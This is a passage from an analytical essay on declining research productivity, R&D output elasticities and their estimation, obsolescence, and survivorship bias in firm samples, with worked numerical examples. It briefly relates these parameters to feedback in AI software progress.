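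In Germany, research productivity fell by an average of 5.2 per cent a year. Boeing and Hünermund call this very close to the US figure, by which they mean the 5.3 per cent fall for the whole US economy. German firms did much better than US firms followed over two decades. Averaged across measures based on sales, employment and revenue per worker, research productivity fell by 5.7 per cent a year in Germany and 10.6 per cent in the United States. When every firm counts equally, research and research productivity appear to have changed less in Germany than in the United States, and Boeing and Hünermund infer that large firms with big research budgets account for most of the average German decline.

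Sales of new products may be the German measure closest to innovation. Research grew by 4.9 per cent a year but research productivity fell by only 3.7 per cent, so the growth rate of these sales must have risen by about 1.2 per cent a year. The whole decline in research productivity in this sample therefore comes from the growth of research. The sample has only 230 firms, so this is a hint at most.

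The Chinese average, a fall of 23.8 per cent a year, is weak evidence of how hard ideas were to find. The typical research budget in the sample rose seven- or eightfold in a decade, and the share of listed firms doing any R&D went from 40 to 91 per cent. For research productivity to hold steady, a firm growing by 10 per cent a year would have had to raise its growth rate to 70 or 80 per cent a year. When Boeing and Hünermund compared 2010–2014 with 2015–2019, the fall was 7.3 per cent a year. They take this as a sign that China is approaching the research frontier. A simpler explanation is that firms can't increase their research budgets eightfold every decade, and the ratio falls more slowly once budget growth slows.

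### Disputes over what the fall means

A review of the debate published by the OECD found considerable agreement that, measured this way, steady proportional progress has tended to require more and more research, though researchers disagree about why.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that dividing this year's growth by this year's researchers ignores the stock of knowledge built up by past research. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on R&D and its R&D stock loses 15 per cent of its value each year. The stock stops growing at about $67 million, because the whole budget is then needed to replace what becomes obsolete. If the firm's technology depends on the stock, growth stops too, and measured research productivity falls to zero, even though each dollar of R&D still adds as much to the stock as it did at the start.

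This is a serious objection to the phrase "harder to find". It weakens the practical conclusion less, because the firm in the example still can't keep growing unless it keeps raising its research budget.

The objection by Fort and colleagues that regulation or market structure might have held growth down applies mainly to the slower-growth part of the decline. In their data on all US firms with patents, a firm's own patenting predicts fairly steady sales growth over four decades, while other factors, including those common to all firms, predict weaker growth after 2002. If they are right, some of the slowdown that Bloom and colleagues count as falling research productivity has nothing to do with research. Their objection doesn't explain away the other two-thirds of the Compustat decline, which would remain if growth had never slowed. (For that part, their evidence is the rise in patents per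 R&D dollar.)

Boeing and Hünermund concede in a later essay for the OECD that the ratio doesn't separate out the effects of business stealing or knowledge spillovers. If less knowledge flowed between firms, a firm's measured research productivity would fall even if its own laboratory worked as well as before.

### From the rate of decline to β and r

The decline also gives an estimate of β, by the same division that gave 0.2 for computer chips (with λ at 1):

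β = annual fall in research productivity / annual growth of A

For the valve maker, growth averaged 7.5 per cent across the two decades, so β is 10.1/7.5, or about 1.35, and the feedback parameter r (which is 1/β when λ is 1) is about 0.74. For the three-decade Compustat samples, Bloom and colleagues report these values of β, with r calculated from them:

| Measure of A | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | 0.9 | 1.1 |
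| Sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Revenue per worker | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Employment | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, so the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Modest changes in the assumptions also shift them. With the faster-growing wage, β for sales is 1.0 and r is exactly 1, while r for market value rises to about 1.25.

The treatment of the slowdown matters more. A fall of 11.1 per cent a year and a β of 1.1 imply that sales in the sample grew by about 10 per cent a year after inflation. That is far faster than the economy, partly because the sample rules discard shrinking decades. Separating the two parts of the decline gives a more general formula:

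β = (λ · growth of research + slowdown in growth) / growth of A

For sales with λ at 1, β is (6.7 + 4.4)/10, or 1.1, and r is 0.9. If weak demand caused the entire slowdown, the 4.4 drops out, β falls to 0.67 and r rises to 1.5. The estimate of r therefore depends on what slowed the firms' sales, which can't be determined from the sales figures.

When growth is steady, λ cancels out of r, but here growth slowed, so λ affects r. Setting λ to 0.75 and keeping the slowdown gives a β of about 0.94 and an r of 0.8. These calculations give a range for r of about 0.6 to 1.5 or more for listed firms, before any correction for firms missing from the data.

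### Sales are not software

Even a precise estimate of r for sales would not answer the question people ask about AI, because the feedback would depend on customers and budgets. If A is a firm's sales, making research effort proportional to A describes a company that always spends the same share of its revenue on research, with skilled wages unchanged. Its growth would gradually slow if r were 0.9 and speed up if r were 1.1.

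For AI software on fixed hardware, A has to be measured so that doubling it doubles research effort. One such measure is the number of AI researchers of a given ability that the same chips can run.

The choice of unit changes β. Suppose a laboratory's research productivity falls by 10 per cent a year. If A is its sales, and they grow by 10 per cent a year, β is 1. If A is the efficiency of its software, and that grows by 40 per cent a year, research productivity still falls by 10 per cent a year (as long as the two growth rates stay in the same proportion), but β is 0.25. With λ at 1, r goes from 1 to 4, although nothing about the laboratory has changed. Similarly, the β of 0.2 for chip density implies an r of 5, but this doesn't mean that chip companies were close to explosive growth, because their research budgets didn't rise in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip.

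## Estimating how much R&D raises a firm's productivity

Dividing a firm's growth by its number of researchers attributes all of the growth to research, even if the firm also opened a second factory. Economists can separate these contributions with a regression that compares firms with similar workforces, equipment and materials but different amounts of past research. The regression estimates the output elasticity of research, θ. Economists disagree about the trend in θ as much as they do about the trend in growth per researcher, even within US manufacturing.

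### The R&D stock and the regression

The method goes back to Zvi Griliches, who set it out in 1979 in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*. He treated research as a kind of capital that a firm accumulates and gradually loses:

K next year = R&D this year + (1 − δ) · K this year

The obsolescence rate, δ, is the share of the stock that loses its commercial value each year. Most researchers set it at 15 per cent, the rate Griliches settled on. At that rate, a firm that starts the year with a stock of $60 million and spends $15 million on R&D ends the year with $66 million. Spending from before the data begin is unknown, so economists usually estimate the opening stock by dividing the first year's R&D by the sum of δ and an assumed growth rate of R&D.

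They then fit this equation across many firms and years, where Y is output and X combines labour, equipment and materials:

log Y = a · log X + θ · log K + other influences

If θ is 0.08, a firm with a 10 per cent larger R&D stock gets about 0.8 per cent more output from the same inputs. Many researchers first calculate total factor productivity and then regress its logarithm on log K, which is equivalent.

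In *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (2009), Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen reviewed half a century of this work. They found that estimates of θ usually fall between 0.01 and 0.25, with a typical value of about 0.08. They warned against treating these estimates as scientific constants, because a firm's return on research depends on its rivals and on the state of the economy.

Estimates of θ also depend heavily on the data. In studies of French manufacturers, θ fell by half when economists distinguished workers by education, because firms that do more research also employ more qualified people. Price indices can have an even larger effect. Griliches estimated a return to R&D of 35.7 per cent across US industries for 1973 to 1989, but only 13.4 per cent when he left out computers, the one industry whose official price index accounted for improvements in quality.

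### The return on an extra dollar

An extra dollar of R&D stock raises K by a fraction 1/K, which raises output by a fraction θ/K. Multiplying by output gives the marginal return:

marginal return = θ · (Y/K)

This is a gross return. Subtracting δ, the share of the stock that goes out of date each year, gives the net return.

Take a compressor maker with sales of $300 million and R&D of $15 million, growing by 5 per cent a year. If that growth has continued for a long time, its R&D stock is $15 million divided by (0.05 + δ). With θ at 0.08, the choice of δ gives these returns:

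| δ | R&D stock | Gross return | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | 24% | 14% |
| 15% | $75 million | 32% | 17% |
| 20% | $60 million | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | $43 million | 56% | 26% |

The gross return more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the firm is the same in both. The estimate of θ hardly depends on δ, because a higher δ shrinks this firm's stock by the same proportion every year. That shifts log K by a constant, which doesn't affect the estimated slope. Several studies that tried values of δ from about 8 to 25 per cent found little difference in θ.

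Nobody knows the depreciation rate, δ, with much precision. In *Measuring the Returns to R&D: The Depreciation Problem*, Hall (2005) estimated it for US manufacturers between 1974 and 2003 and got a rate near zero from production data but 20 to 40 per cent from stock market values. An elasticity is therefore more reliable than a return calculated from it.

### Why a simple regression misleads

Suppose well-managed firms produce 20 per cent more than other firms from the same inputs and also have twice the R&D stock. Comparing the two groups would give a θ of 0.26 (log 1.2 divided by log 2) even if R&D had no effect on productivity.

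Firm fixed effects control for lasting differences between firms by giving each firm its own constant, so the regression compares a firm with itself in other years. But firms change their research budgets slowly. In one large set of US firms, the variance of R&D growth within firms was only about 4 per cent of the variance in R&D levels. With so little real variation left, errors in the data matter more and tend to push θ, the estimated effect of R&D, towards zero. Mergers can push it up, because a firm's research and sales both jump when it buys another company.

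Fixed effects also don't help if managers raise R&D when they expect a good year. In that case, economists need an instrument, something that changes a firm's R&D but has no other connection to its productivity. A common choice is the research tax credit, since changes in tax law make R&D cheaper for some firms than for others.

Productivity also persists. A firm that was ahead four years ago is probably still ahead, and a regression that ignores this may credit its current R&D with an old advantage. Lashkari and Pearce, in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, therefore include past productivity, Z, in their equation:

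log Z next period = b · log R&D + φ · log Z this period + firm constant + error

Each period lasts four years. The coefficient b is a short-run effect. If R&D is permanently 1 per cent higher, productivity ends up b/(1 − φ) per cent higher, and this long-run effect is the one to compare with θ.

Combining past productivity with fixed effects introduces Nickell bias. Fixed effects subtract each firm's average, and in a short panel that average includes shocks that the equation is meant to leave in the error. As a result, the estimate of φ is too low, and the estimate of b can be wrong too.

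System GMM (the generalised method of moments) avoids this by estimating two versions of the equation together:

1. Subtract each period's equation from the next one, so that the firm's constant cancels. Use productivity and R&D from at least two periods earlier as instruments for the changes.
2. Keep the original equation in levels, and use past *changes* in productivity and R&D as its instruments.

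The levels equation helps because past levels of a persistent series predict its later changes poorly. But it requires the extra assumption that past changes are unrelated to a firm's permanent quality. The Hansen test can check whether the instruments are consistent with one another.

### Rising elasticities in census data

Ando and colleagues used US government records to match firms' R&D to the productivity of their individual factories, giving over 670,000 yearly observations. They assume a firm's knowledge reaches all its factories, and they relate each factory's productivity to its parent's R&D one year earlier. Their sample includes private companies, and they reweight it so that the mix of industries and firm sizes stays the same as the R&D survey expands.

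Their main estimates of θ, 0.010 for 1977–1991 and 0.019 for 2008–2018, are low by historical standards. The following table gives other versions, which regress output on inputs and R&D directly, along with their marginal returns:

| Estimate | 1977–1991 | 1992–1999 | 2000–2007 | 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ, factories compared within an industry | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| θ, each factory compared with itself | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
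| θ, listed firms compared with themselves | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Marginal return if δ is 10% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 15.1% | 16.5% |
| Marginal return if δ is 15% | 8.8% | 5.8% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| Marginal return if δ is 30% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 44.7% | 48.3% |

The second row is the best evidence for the rise, because permanent differences between factories can't explain it. The tax-credit version adds less evidence than it seems to. Ando and colleagues predict each firm's R&D from both its tax credit and a constant for that firm, then compare different firms using the predictions. A permanently better firm that always spends more will still have higher predicted R&D, so it isn't surprising that θ again rises from 0.010 to 0.019.

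The third row covers only companies that reported in both 1976 and 2018, so every firm in it survived for four decades. These elasticities are close to the historical 0.08 and have been roughly flat since the 1990s. The census figures may be so much lower partly because the census includes many small firms. Firms with fewer than 100 employees had a θ of about zero, while firms with the largest sales in their industry had about 0.018, more than twice the figure for the rest.

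Ando and colleagues' figures show marginal returns rising between 2.6-fold and threefold, depending on δ, although they describe the increase as a doubling. Most of it came between the 1990s and the 2000s, when the return at a δ of 15 per cent rose from 5.8 to 21.6 per cent, while θ rose only from 0.009 to 0.014 (in the version that uses the R&D stock). For both to be true, the typical firm's R&D stock must have fallen by more than half relative to its sales, even though R&D across the economy was growing faster than output. Perhaps the typical firm spent less on R&D relative to its sales while a few heavy spenders drove the national total. Whatever the reason, the rise in θ is better established than the rise in returns.

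### Obsolescence caused by rivals

If research pays so much better, firms should do more of it until the return on the last dollar falls to its cost. An R&D dollar loses a share δ of its value each year and could have earned interest at a rate r* elsewhere, so it breaks even when its gross return is r* + δ. Real interest rates on ten-year US government debt fell from 6.9 per cent in 1982 to 1.2 per cent in 2018, and tax treatment of R&D became more generous. Both changes should have lowered the break-even return. Ando and colleagues also looked for signs that firms were finding it harder to expand their research, or were holding down researchers' pay, and found none. By elimination, they conclude that δ must have risen.

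They think rivals are responsible. VisiCalc, the personal computer spreadsheet launched in 1979, soon faced more than 18 competitors. In 1983 Lotus released a better design that took over the market, and much of what VisiCalc's developers had learned lost its commercial value. If research has become more effective at improving products, it also does more to make other firms' products obsolete.

To test this, Ando and colleagues related each firm's R&D to what its rivals in the same narrow industry had spent the year before. A firm that expects rivals to displace its products has less reason to invest. The coefficient on rivals' R&D went from −0.87 in 1977–1991 to −2.13 in 2008–2018, although the effect is weaker for large firms and can even be positive. Using a model of how firms choose their R&D, they convert these results into obsolescence rates:

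| Period | Estimated δ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1991 | 12.3% | 5.8 points |
| 1992–1999 | 8.0% | 2.8 points |
| 2000–2007 | 23.9% | 6.0 points |
| 2008–2018 | 31.5% | 7.5 points |

The rise of 19 points is about twice its standard error, if the errors in the two periods are independent. That is moderate evidence, and it holds only if rivals' research discourages a firm's R&D mainly by making its products obsolete. A firm might instead cut its R&D because it can copy its rivals. Rivals' patents should then discourage its R&D too, but Bessen and Wang found in earlier work that they don't. Competition for scarce scientists might also explain the cuts, but scientists' and engineers' pay fell by about 5 per cent relative to other workers' between 1988 and 2018.

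Song Ma's *Technological Obsolescence* supports the mechanism, though not the upward trend. Ma used patents to measure how outdated each firm's technology had become, and found that higher obsolescence was followed by substantially lower growth and productivity. The link was stronger in competitive product markets.

The argument by elimination is weaker. A higher δ raises the return a firm needs, but it also shrinks K, which raises the return the firm appears to get. For 2008–2018, with interest at 1.2 per cent and a δ of 10 per cent, firms needed 11.2 per cent and got 16.5. With a δ of 30 per cent, they needed 31.2 per cent and got 48.3. A higher δ therefore widens the gap, so faster obsolescence can't explain it.

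The same problem affects their suggestion that *net* returns may have stayed the same. Ando and colleagues compare the 19-point rise in δ with increases in gross returns of 10 to 32 points, but each of those increases assumes that δ stayed fixed. If δ rose from 12.3 to 31.5 per cent, interpolating between their figures (and extrapolating slightly at the top) gives a gross return of about 7.5 per cent in the first period and 51 per cent in the last. Net returns would then have risen by more than 20 points. These levels are rough, since the ratio of output to R&D stock varies enormously across firms, but they don't support the idea that rising obsolescence cancelled the gain in gross returns.

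Faster obsolescence could still help explain why productivity growth has been slow. In a revised version of their paper, Ando and colleagues emphasise that it slows the build-up of R&D stocks, so a higher θ needn't produce faster growth. Faster obsolescence may also discourage productive firms from expanding. In *Is R&D rivalry slowing the growth of productive firms?*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that firms facing more technological rivalry expand less when their productivity rises. They estimate that growing rivalry accounts for most of the decline since 1997 in the movement of jobs between firms.

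### Falling elasticities in later years

Lashkari and Pearce start from the puzzle that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by 1.33 per cent a year between 1987 and 2007 but did not grow between 2010 and 2022, even though R&D rose relative to both sales and employment. R&D rose in this way among large and small firms and in fast- and slow-growing industries.

They compare estimates of b for 1987–2006 with estimates for the full period, 1987–2022. If R&D has become less effective, adding the later years should lower b. They don't estimate the later years separately because excluding the financial crisis leaves only three four-year periods. That is too few for system GMM to give plausible results. About half the observations in their full industry sample come from the earlier period, so any fall in b probably understates the change in recent years.

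Without year effects, the estimate of b for Compustat firms falls from 0.103 to 0.066 when output per worker is the measure of productivity. Adding year effects moves both estimates towards zero and narrows the gap between them.

Lashkari and Pearce's results for whole industries are more consistent. They find that b falls with and without year effects, under several industry weightings, and for both labour productivity and total factor productivity. Their June 2026 slides give four pairs of estimates for total factor productivity. In one pair, b falls from 0.0183 to 0.0132, but the standard errors are 0.0096 and 0.0059, so the fall is smaller than either of them. Across the four pairs, the fall is between about 0.5 and 1.3 times the standard error of the earlier estimate. All four pairs use the same industries and years, so their agreement is less persuasive than agreement among four separate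 studies would be.

The Hansen test raises another doubt, because only one of the four pairs passes in both periods at the 5 per cent level. Lashkari and Pearce attribute the failures to uneven variation in the errors, but they also describe the test as robust to such variation, so the failures are hard to dismiss. In the pair that passes, b falls from 0.0258 to 0.0122 and φ from 0.737 to 0.714, so the long-run elasticity falls from about 0.10 to 0.04. This large drop is the best single result in favour of their conclusion, though it too is imprecise.

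### Knott's research quotient

A regression across firms gives one average θ. Anne Marie Knott, a strategy professor at Washington University in St. Louis, instead estimates a separate elasticity for each company, which she calls its research quotient, or RQ. RQ is the percentage by which revenue rises when R&D rises by 1 per cent and other inputs stay the same.

Knott found that the returns to companies' R&D fell by 65 per cent over three decades, according to WashU Olin Business School's *Good news* (2017). That is about 3.5 per cent a year, much slower than the fall of about 9 per cent a year that Bloom and colleagues found in growth per researcher among listed firms. Knott argues that companies have become worse at R&D but could improve.

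Estimating a separate elasticity for each company lets a manager compare companies, but each estimate rests on few observations of a budget that barely changes from year to year. Averaging over many companies reduces the noise but wouldn't remove an error common to all of them. *Is R&D Getting Harder, or Are Companies Just Getting Worse At It?*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, notes that the decline in RQ resembles the slowdown in US economic growth. This is weak evidence that worse R&D caused the slowdown, because a general slowdown in sales could also lower measured RQ if the estimates don't fully separate it from the effect of research.

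### Whether the findings conflict

| Estimate | Sample | Periods compared | Controls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ando and colleagues, θ | Factories, including private firms' | 1977–1991 and 2008–2018 | Year and industry effects | 0.010 to 0.019 |
| Ando and colleagues, θ | Listed firms that survived | 1977–1991 and 2008–2018 | Year and firm effects | 0.070 to 0.089 |
| Lashkari and Pearce, b | Listed firms | 1987–2006 and 1987–2022 | Firm effects, past productivity | 0.103 to 0.066 |
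| Lashkari and Pearce, b | Whole industries | 1987–2006 and 1987–2022 | Year and industry effects, past productivity | 0.0258 to 0.0122 |
| Knott, RQ | Individual companies | Three decades | Other inputs | Down 65% |

The difference in periods doesn't explain the disagreement. Ando and colleagues' main estimate of θ rose from 0.013 in 2000–2007 to 0.019 in 2008–2018. Lashkari and Pearce's estimate of b falls when they extend their sample, and 2008–2018 makes up most of the extension.

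The choice of firms explains some of it. Among the surviving listed firms, all of the rise in θ came before 2008, and θ barely changed between the 2000s (0.092) and the 2010s (0.089). The recent increase therefore comes from the broader census sample. Lashkari and Pearce's firm-level estimates don't cover private companies.

Year effects probably matter more. Suppose one firm always has 10 per cent more R&D than another and is 1 per cent more productive. Both then double their R&D, but neither becomes more productive. Comparing the two firms within any year still gives an elasticity of about 0.1, but comparing each firm with its own past gives zero. A regression without year effects mixes these comparisons, so b falls whenever R&D rises across all firms while their productivity stalls. The drop from 0.103 to 0.066 therefore partly reflects the manufacturing slowdown. It could mean that ideas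 have become harder to find for everyone, but weak demand after the financial crisis would produce a similar drop.

Year effects also remove a smaller difference between the two studies. Lashkari and Pearce deflate R&D by skilled wages, while Ando and colleagues use a price index for R&D. Changing the deflator shifts every firm's log R&D by the same amount in a given year, so it does not affect the estimate when year effects are included.

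The industry results are harder to reconcile with a rising θ, because b falls in them even with year effects. But they don't measure the same thing as a firm's own θ, which business stealing can raise with little benefit to the industry. Lashkari and Pearce acknowledge in a footnote that faster obsolescence or weaker knowledge spillovers would be consistent with both Ando and colleagues' results and slower productivity growth.

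The decline Knott found conflicts with the rise Ando and colleagues found among surviving listed firms, since both describe what companies gain from their own R&D. Ando and colleagues' sample leaves out firms that closed or merged before 2018, and including them might reduce the difference.

There is no contradiction between a higher return on the marginal dollar and lower growth per researcher. Consider a firm at two dates, with a skilled wage of $100,000 at both:

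| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 million | $200 million |
| R&D spending | $5 million | $12 million |
| Effective researchers | 50 | 120 |
| R&D stock | $25 million | $40 million |
| θ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| δ | 10% | 25% |
| Gross marginal return | 20% | 50% |
| Net marginal return | 10% | 25% |
| Growth of R&D stock | 10% | 5% |
| Productivity growth from R&D | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth per researcher, in percentage points | 0.010 | 0.004 |

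At the later date, $10 million of the $12 million budget only replaces knowledge that has gone out of date, so the R&D stock grows half as fast. But θ has doubled, so R&D still adds 0.5 per cent a year to productivity. The firm has 2.4 times as many researchers, so growth per researcher has fallen by 58 per cent. Its managers still have good reason to spend more, because each extra dollar of R&D stock now brings in 50 cents of output a year instead of 20.

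## What happens when failing firms drop out of the sample

Calculating a firm's growth per researcher, or relating its productivity to its past R&D, takes years of data on that firm. Firms that go bankrupt or leave the stock market often drop out of the sample too early to be included, and they differ from the firms that remain. The resulting survivorship bias usually makes research look more productive than it is, but it can also make productivity appear to fall when it hasn't, or hide a real decline.

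### Who the sample rules remove

Bloom and colleagues started with 15,128 firms. When they measured ideas by sales, they followed 1,712 of these firms for two decades, 469 for three and 149 for four. They describe the largest group as firms observed for "only two decades", so the groups probably don't overlap. If so, they used 2,330 firms, 15 per cent of the starting number.

Each of their rules removes a different kind of firm:

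- **Three yearly growth figures in a decade.** This removes firms with only a brief record, whether they collapsed soon after listing or a larger company quickly bought them.
- **Positive average growth.** This removes any decade in which a firm shrank, even if it recovered later.
- **Two consecutive decades of data.** This removes a company that listed in 1991 and went bankrupt in 1999, however good its accounts were in between. It also removes a thriving company that listed in 2011, because there is no earlier decade to compare.

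The short records matter most. Even when Bloom and colleagues dropped the growth rule, they could follow only 986 firms, or 6.5 per cent, for three decades. Many of the other 14,142 listed too late to be followed that long or sold themselves at a good price, but others failed, and the starting data include their accounts up to the point of failure.

### A fall that never happened

Suppose 400 firms each have 100 effective researchers for two decades. In each decade, a firm is equally likely to grow by 12 per cent a year or shrink by 4 per cent a year, regardless of how it did in the other decade. Average growth is (12 − 4)/2, or 4 per cent a year, in both decades, so true research productivity is constant at 0.04 percentage points of growth per researcher.

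| First decade | Second decade | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| +12% | +12% | 100 |
| +12% | −4% | 100 |
| −4% | +12% | 100 |
| −4% | −4% | 100 |

Suppose the 200 firms with a bad first decade close before the second one starts, which removes the last two rows. An economist who follows firms across both decades is left with the other 200, which all grew by 12 per cent in the first decade. In the second, half do well and half do badly, so they average 4 per cent. Research productivity seems to fall from 0.12 to 0.04, although research works exactly as well as before. Over ten years that is a fall of 11 per cent a year, not far from the 13.6 per cent that Bloom and colleagues report for firms followed over two decades.

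If the economist keeps only firms that grew in both decades, 100 remain, and their figure is 12 per cent in each decade. This removes the false fall, but the level is three times too high.

This second filter also hides real declines. If the chance of a good second decade drops to one quarter, average growth in that decade is 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 4 = 0 per cent, so research no longer produces any growth on average. The filter now keeps 50 firms instead of 100, but those firms still grow 12 per cent in both decades.

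| Firms in the sample | Growth if the odds stay the same | Growth if the odds get worse |
|---|---|---|
| All 400, with none closing | 4%, then 4% | 4%, then 0% |
| Those that survived the first decade | 12%, then 4% | 12%, then 0% |
| Those that grew in both decades | 12%, then 12% | 12%, then 12% |

Growth rates vary widely between firms in real data, so excluding firms that aren't growing hides only part of a decline in average growth. For example, growth rates might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the true average then falls from 4 per cent to zero, the average among growing firms falls from 8.1 to 6.4 per cent.

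The two filters bias the trend in opposite directions. Requiring a firm to survive a decade raises measured growth in that decade, which inflates the early decades most and creates a false decline. Requiring it to grow in every decade raises measured growth in all of them and flattens the trend. Bloom and colleagues' main sample applies both filters, so the net direction of the bias isn't obvious. Takeovers can also make research seem to improve. If rivals buy the 200 most successful firms after the first decade, the remaining firms show growth of −4 per cent and then 4 per cent.

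Selection also affects the measured growth of research. Suppose firms increase their research by half after a good decade and cut it by half after a bad one. Average research per firm doesn't change, but among firms that had a good decade it rises by 50 per cent. The Compustat figures show a similar pattern. With firms weighted equally, research grew by about 1.7 per cent a year at the firms that the growth rule removed from the three-decade sample, against 6.7 per cent at the firms that stayed in. Firms that vanished altogether may have expanded their research even less.

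### Growing up and arriving late

Young listed companies often grow fast and then slow down, which can look like falling research productivity even if no firm fails. Suppose every firm grows by 15 per cent a year in its first decade on the stock market and by 5 per cent in its second, with 100 researchers throughout. For firms that listed in 1980, measured research productivity then falls by two-thirds between the 1980s and the 1990s. But firms that listed in 1990 are just as productive in their first decade as the 1980 group was, so ideas have not become harder to find for a firm of a given age.

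Bloom and colleagues compare each firm with itself a decade earlier, so their calculation can't separate the effects of ageing from a change in the difficulty of research. Comparing firms of the same age in different decades would help separate the two.

Fort and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They estimate how fast sales per worker grew at continuing US firms with patents, after accounting for each firm's size, age and patent growth. This adjusted growth rose until the early 1990s and then declined, but by the 2010s it had fallen only to about its late-1970s level. Some of the peak reflects an expansion of the economic census in 1992. So ageing could explain at least some of the slowdown that economists see when they follow the same firms for decades. The evidence is indirect, because sales per worker can behave very differently from sales.

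The timing of a firm's entry into the data adds to the problem, because companies tend to list after a run of success. If a firm lists in 1987 and its accounts cover 1986 to 1989, it has the three growth figures it needs, and those years represent the whole 1980s. Its later decades will probably look worse simply because they don't include a listing.

Firms that enter the sample when they start to report R&D also add to the false decline, even if they reported a little before. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on research but labels only $1 million of it as R&D. Ten years later it spends $8 million and reports all of it. Its true research spending has grown by 4.7 per cent a year, but its reported spending by 21 per cent.

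### Why exit distorts θ

Exit also biases estimates of θ, the output elasticity of R&D. A firm with a large R&D stock has more products and patents to fall back on, so it can survive a bad year that would close a firm with a small stock. The firms with small stocks that remain in the data are the ones that had good luck, while those with large stocks include both lucky and unlucky firms. A regression that compares the two groups therefore underestimates θ.

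Suppose the true θ is 0.10 and large firms have ten times the R&D stock of small ones. With other inputs equal, large firms' log output should be higher by 0.10 × ln(10), or 0.23. Luck adds 0.10 to each firm's log output or subtracts 0.10, with equal chance. If every unlucky small firm closes and every large firm survives, the average effect of luck is +0.10 among the small survivors and zero among the large firms. The measured gap between the groups shrinks to 0.13, and the regression gives a θ of about 0.057 instead of 0.10.

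A change in which firms survive can therefore raise or lower θ even when research itself hasn't changed. If investors later become willing to fund small firms through bad years, the estimate in this example rises from 0.057 to 0.10. This could explain some of the rise in θ that Ando and colleagues found, although they give no direct evidence that small research firms became more likely to survive.

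Olley and Pakes (1996) developed the standard correction in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, while studying physical capital, where the same problem arises. In *Capital-Reallocation Frictions and Trade Shocks*, Lanteri, Medina and Tan found that manufacturers with more capital were less likely to close even when their productivity was fairly low.

The correction relies on the idea that managers know their firm's productivity, and economists can infer it from how much the firm invests. It has three steps:

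1. Regress output on labour and a flexible function of capital and investment. Among firms with the same capital, those that invest more should be the more productive ones, so this function stands in for productivity and the regression gives the effect of labour.
2. Use capital and investment to estimate each firm's chance of surviving to the next period.
3. Estimate the effect of capital on the survivors' output, controlling for their earlier productivity and their estimated chance of survival.

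The last control removes the selection bias. A firm that survived with only a 40 per cent chance probably had good luck, but economists can infer little about the luck of a survivor that had a 99 per cent chance. To estimate θ, they can add the R&D stock as a second kind of capital in all three steps.

Olley and Pakes found that their method gave markedly different and more plausible estimates than the usual methods. This doesn't show how much of the difference came from correcting for exit, because the method also corrects for managers choosing inputs based on what they know about productivity. Ando and colleagues use a method derived from it to estimate the effects of labour, equipment and materials. Their method accounts for the choice of inputs, but it doesn't by itself correct the later comparison of R&D and productivity for the absence of firms that closed.

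The survival step works only if exit depends solely on productivity and observable variables such as capital. Utamaru examines the case where firms also see demand before deciding whether to exit. A productive firm may then close because its customers have disappeared, so productivity and capital alone no longer explain which firms survive. Utamaru calculates that an error of this kind, a bias of 0.07 in the coefficient on capital, can shift measured productivity by up to 0.7 log points, or a factor of two.

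### Listed firms and everyone else

Industry totals include the effects of failure, so comparing them with individual firms' results gives some idea of how much exit matters. Olley and Pakes found that productivity growth in the US telecommunications equipment industry rose after deregulation, even though average productivity growth at individual plants did not. Capital had moved towards more productive plants, partly because unproductive ones shut down. Averaging the productivity growth of surviving plants would have missed the industry's improvement.

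Fort and colleagues found that continuing firms account for most of the sales growth among US firms with patents, whereas new firms contribute most among firms without patents. Leaving out entry and exit would miss relatively little of patenting firms' growth over the five-year intervals in their data, but far more firms enter and exit over the 20 or 30 years that Bloom and colleagues cover.

Lashkari and Pearce compare listed manufacturing firms in Compustat with official productivity statistics for the whole sector, and find that annual growth in labour productivity fell by about 4 percentage points in both between 1987–2007 and 2010–2022. This suggests that the slowdown didn't result from studying only listed firms. The test is imperfect because the official statistics include the listed firms, which brings the two figures closer together. They also measure growth only at continuing firms,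 which amounts to assuming that firms entering or leaving improved at the same rate. They acknowledge that this method would miss any shift in entry and exit between the two periods.

Fort and colleagues found that patents per dollar of R&D rose across all US firms but fell among Compustat firms. They warn that Compustat covers a shrinking share of patents, partly because more firms stay private, and that this shrinking coverage can be mistaken for falling research efficiency.

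Survival may also help explain why Ando and colleagues' estimates of θ are so much higher for long-lived listed firms than for manufacturing as a whole. They found no statistically significant effect of R&D on productivity at firms less than five years old, and a sample of long-lived firms leaves out many of these. The gap is too large to attribute to firm failures alone, though, since the two samples differ in other ways.

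### What each remedy assumes

The simplest remedy is to average all the firms present in each decade, whether or not they appear in the other. In the 400-firm example, this gives the correct answer of 4 per cent in both decades, even if the 200 failures close in between. It works there because the survivors' prospects are no different from those of other firms. When they are different, the change in the mix of firms can itself create a trend.

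**Flooring low growth** means replacing any growth rate below some minimum with that minimum. If all 400 firms stay in the data, a 1 per cent floor gives an average of 6.5 per cent in both decades, so the level is too high but the trend is right. If the odds get worse in the second decade, measured growth falls from 6.5 to 3.75 per cent when it should fall to zero. The floor also cannot correct for closed firms that are missing from the data. Without the 200 early failures, the survivors average 12 per cent in the first decade and 6.5 in the second, so part of the false decline remains.

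The estimated decline in research productivity also depends on the floor set for growth. Suppose a firm's growth drops from 10 per cent to −3 per cent over 20 years while its research stays the same. Its research productivity falls by 11.5 per cent a year with a floor of 1 per cent, and by 23 per cent a year with a floor of 0.1 per cent.

**Counting exits as losses** brings the closed firms back in. Fort and colleagues measure growth like this:

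growth = (later sales − earlier sales) / average of the two

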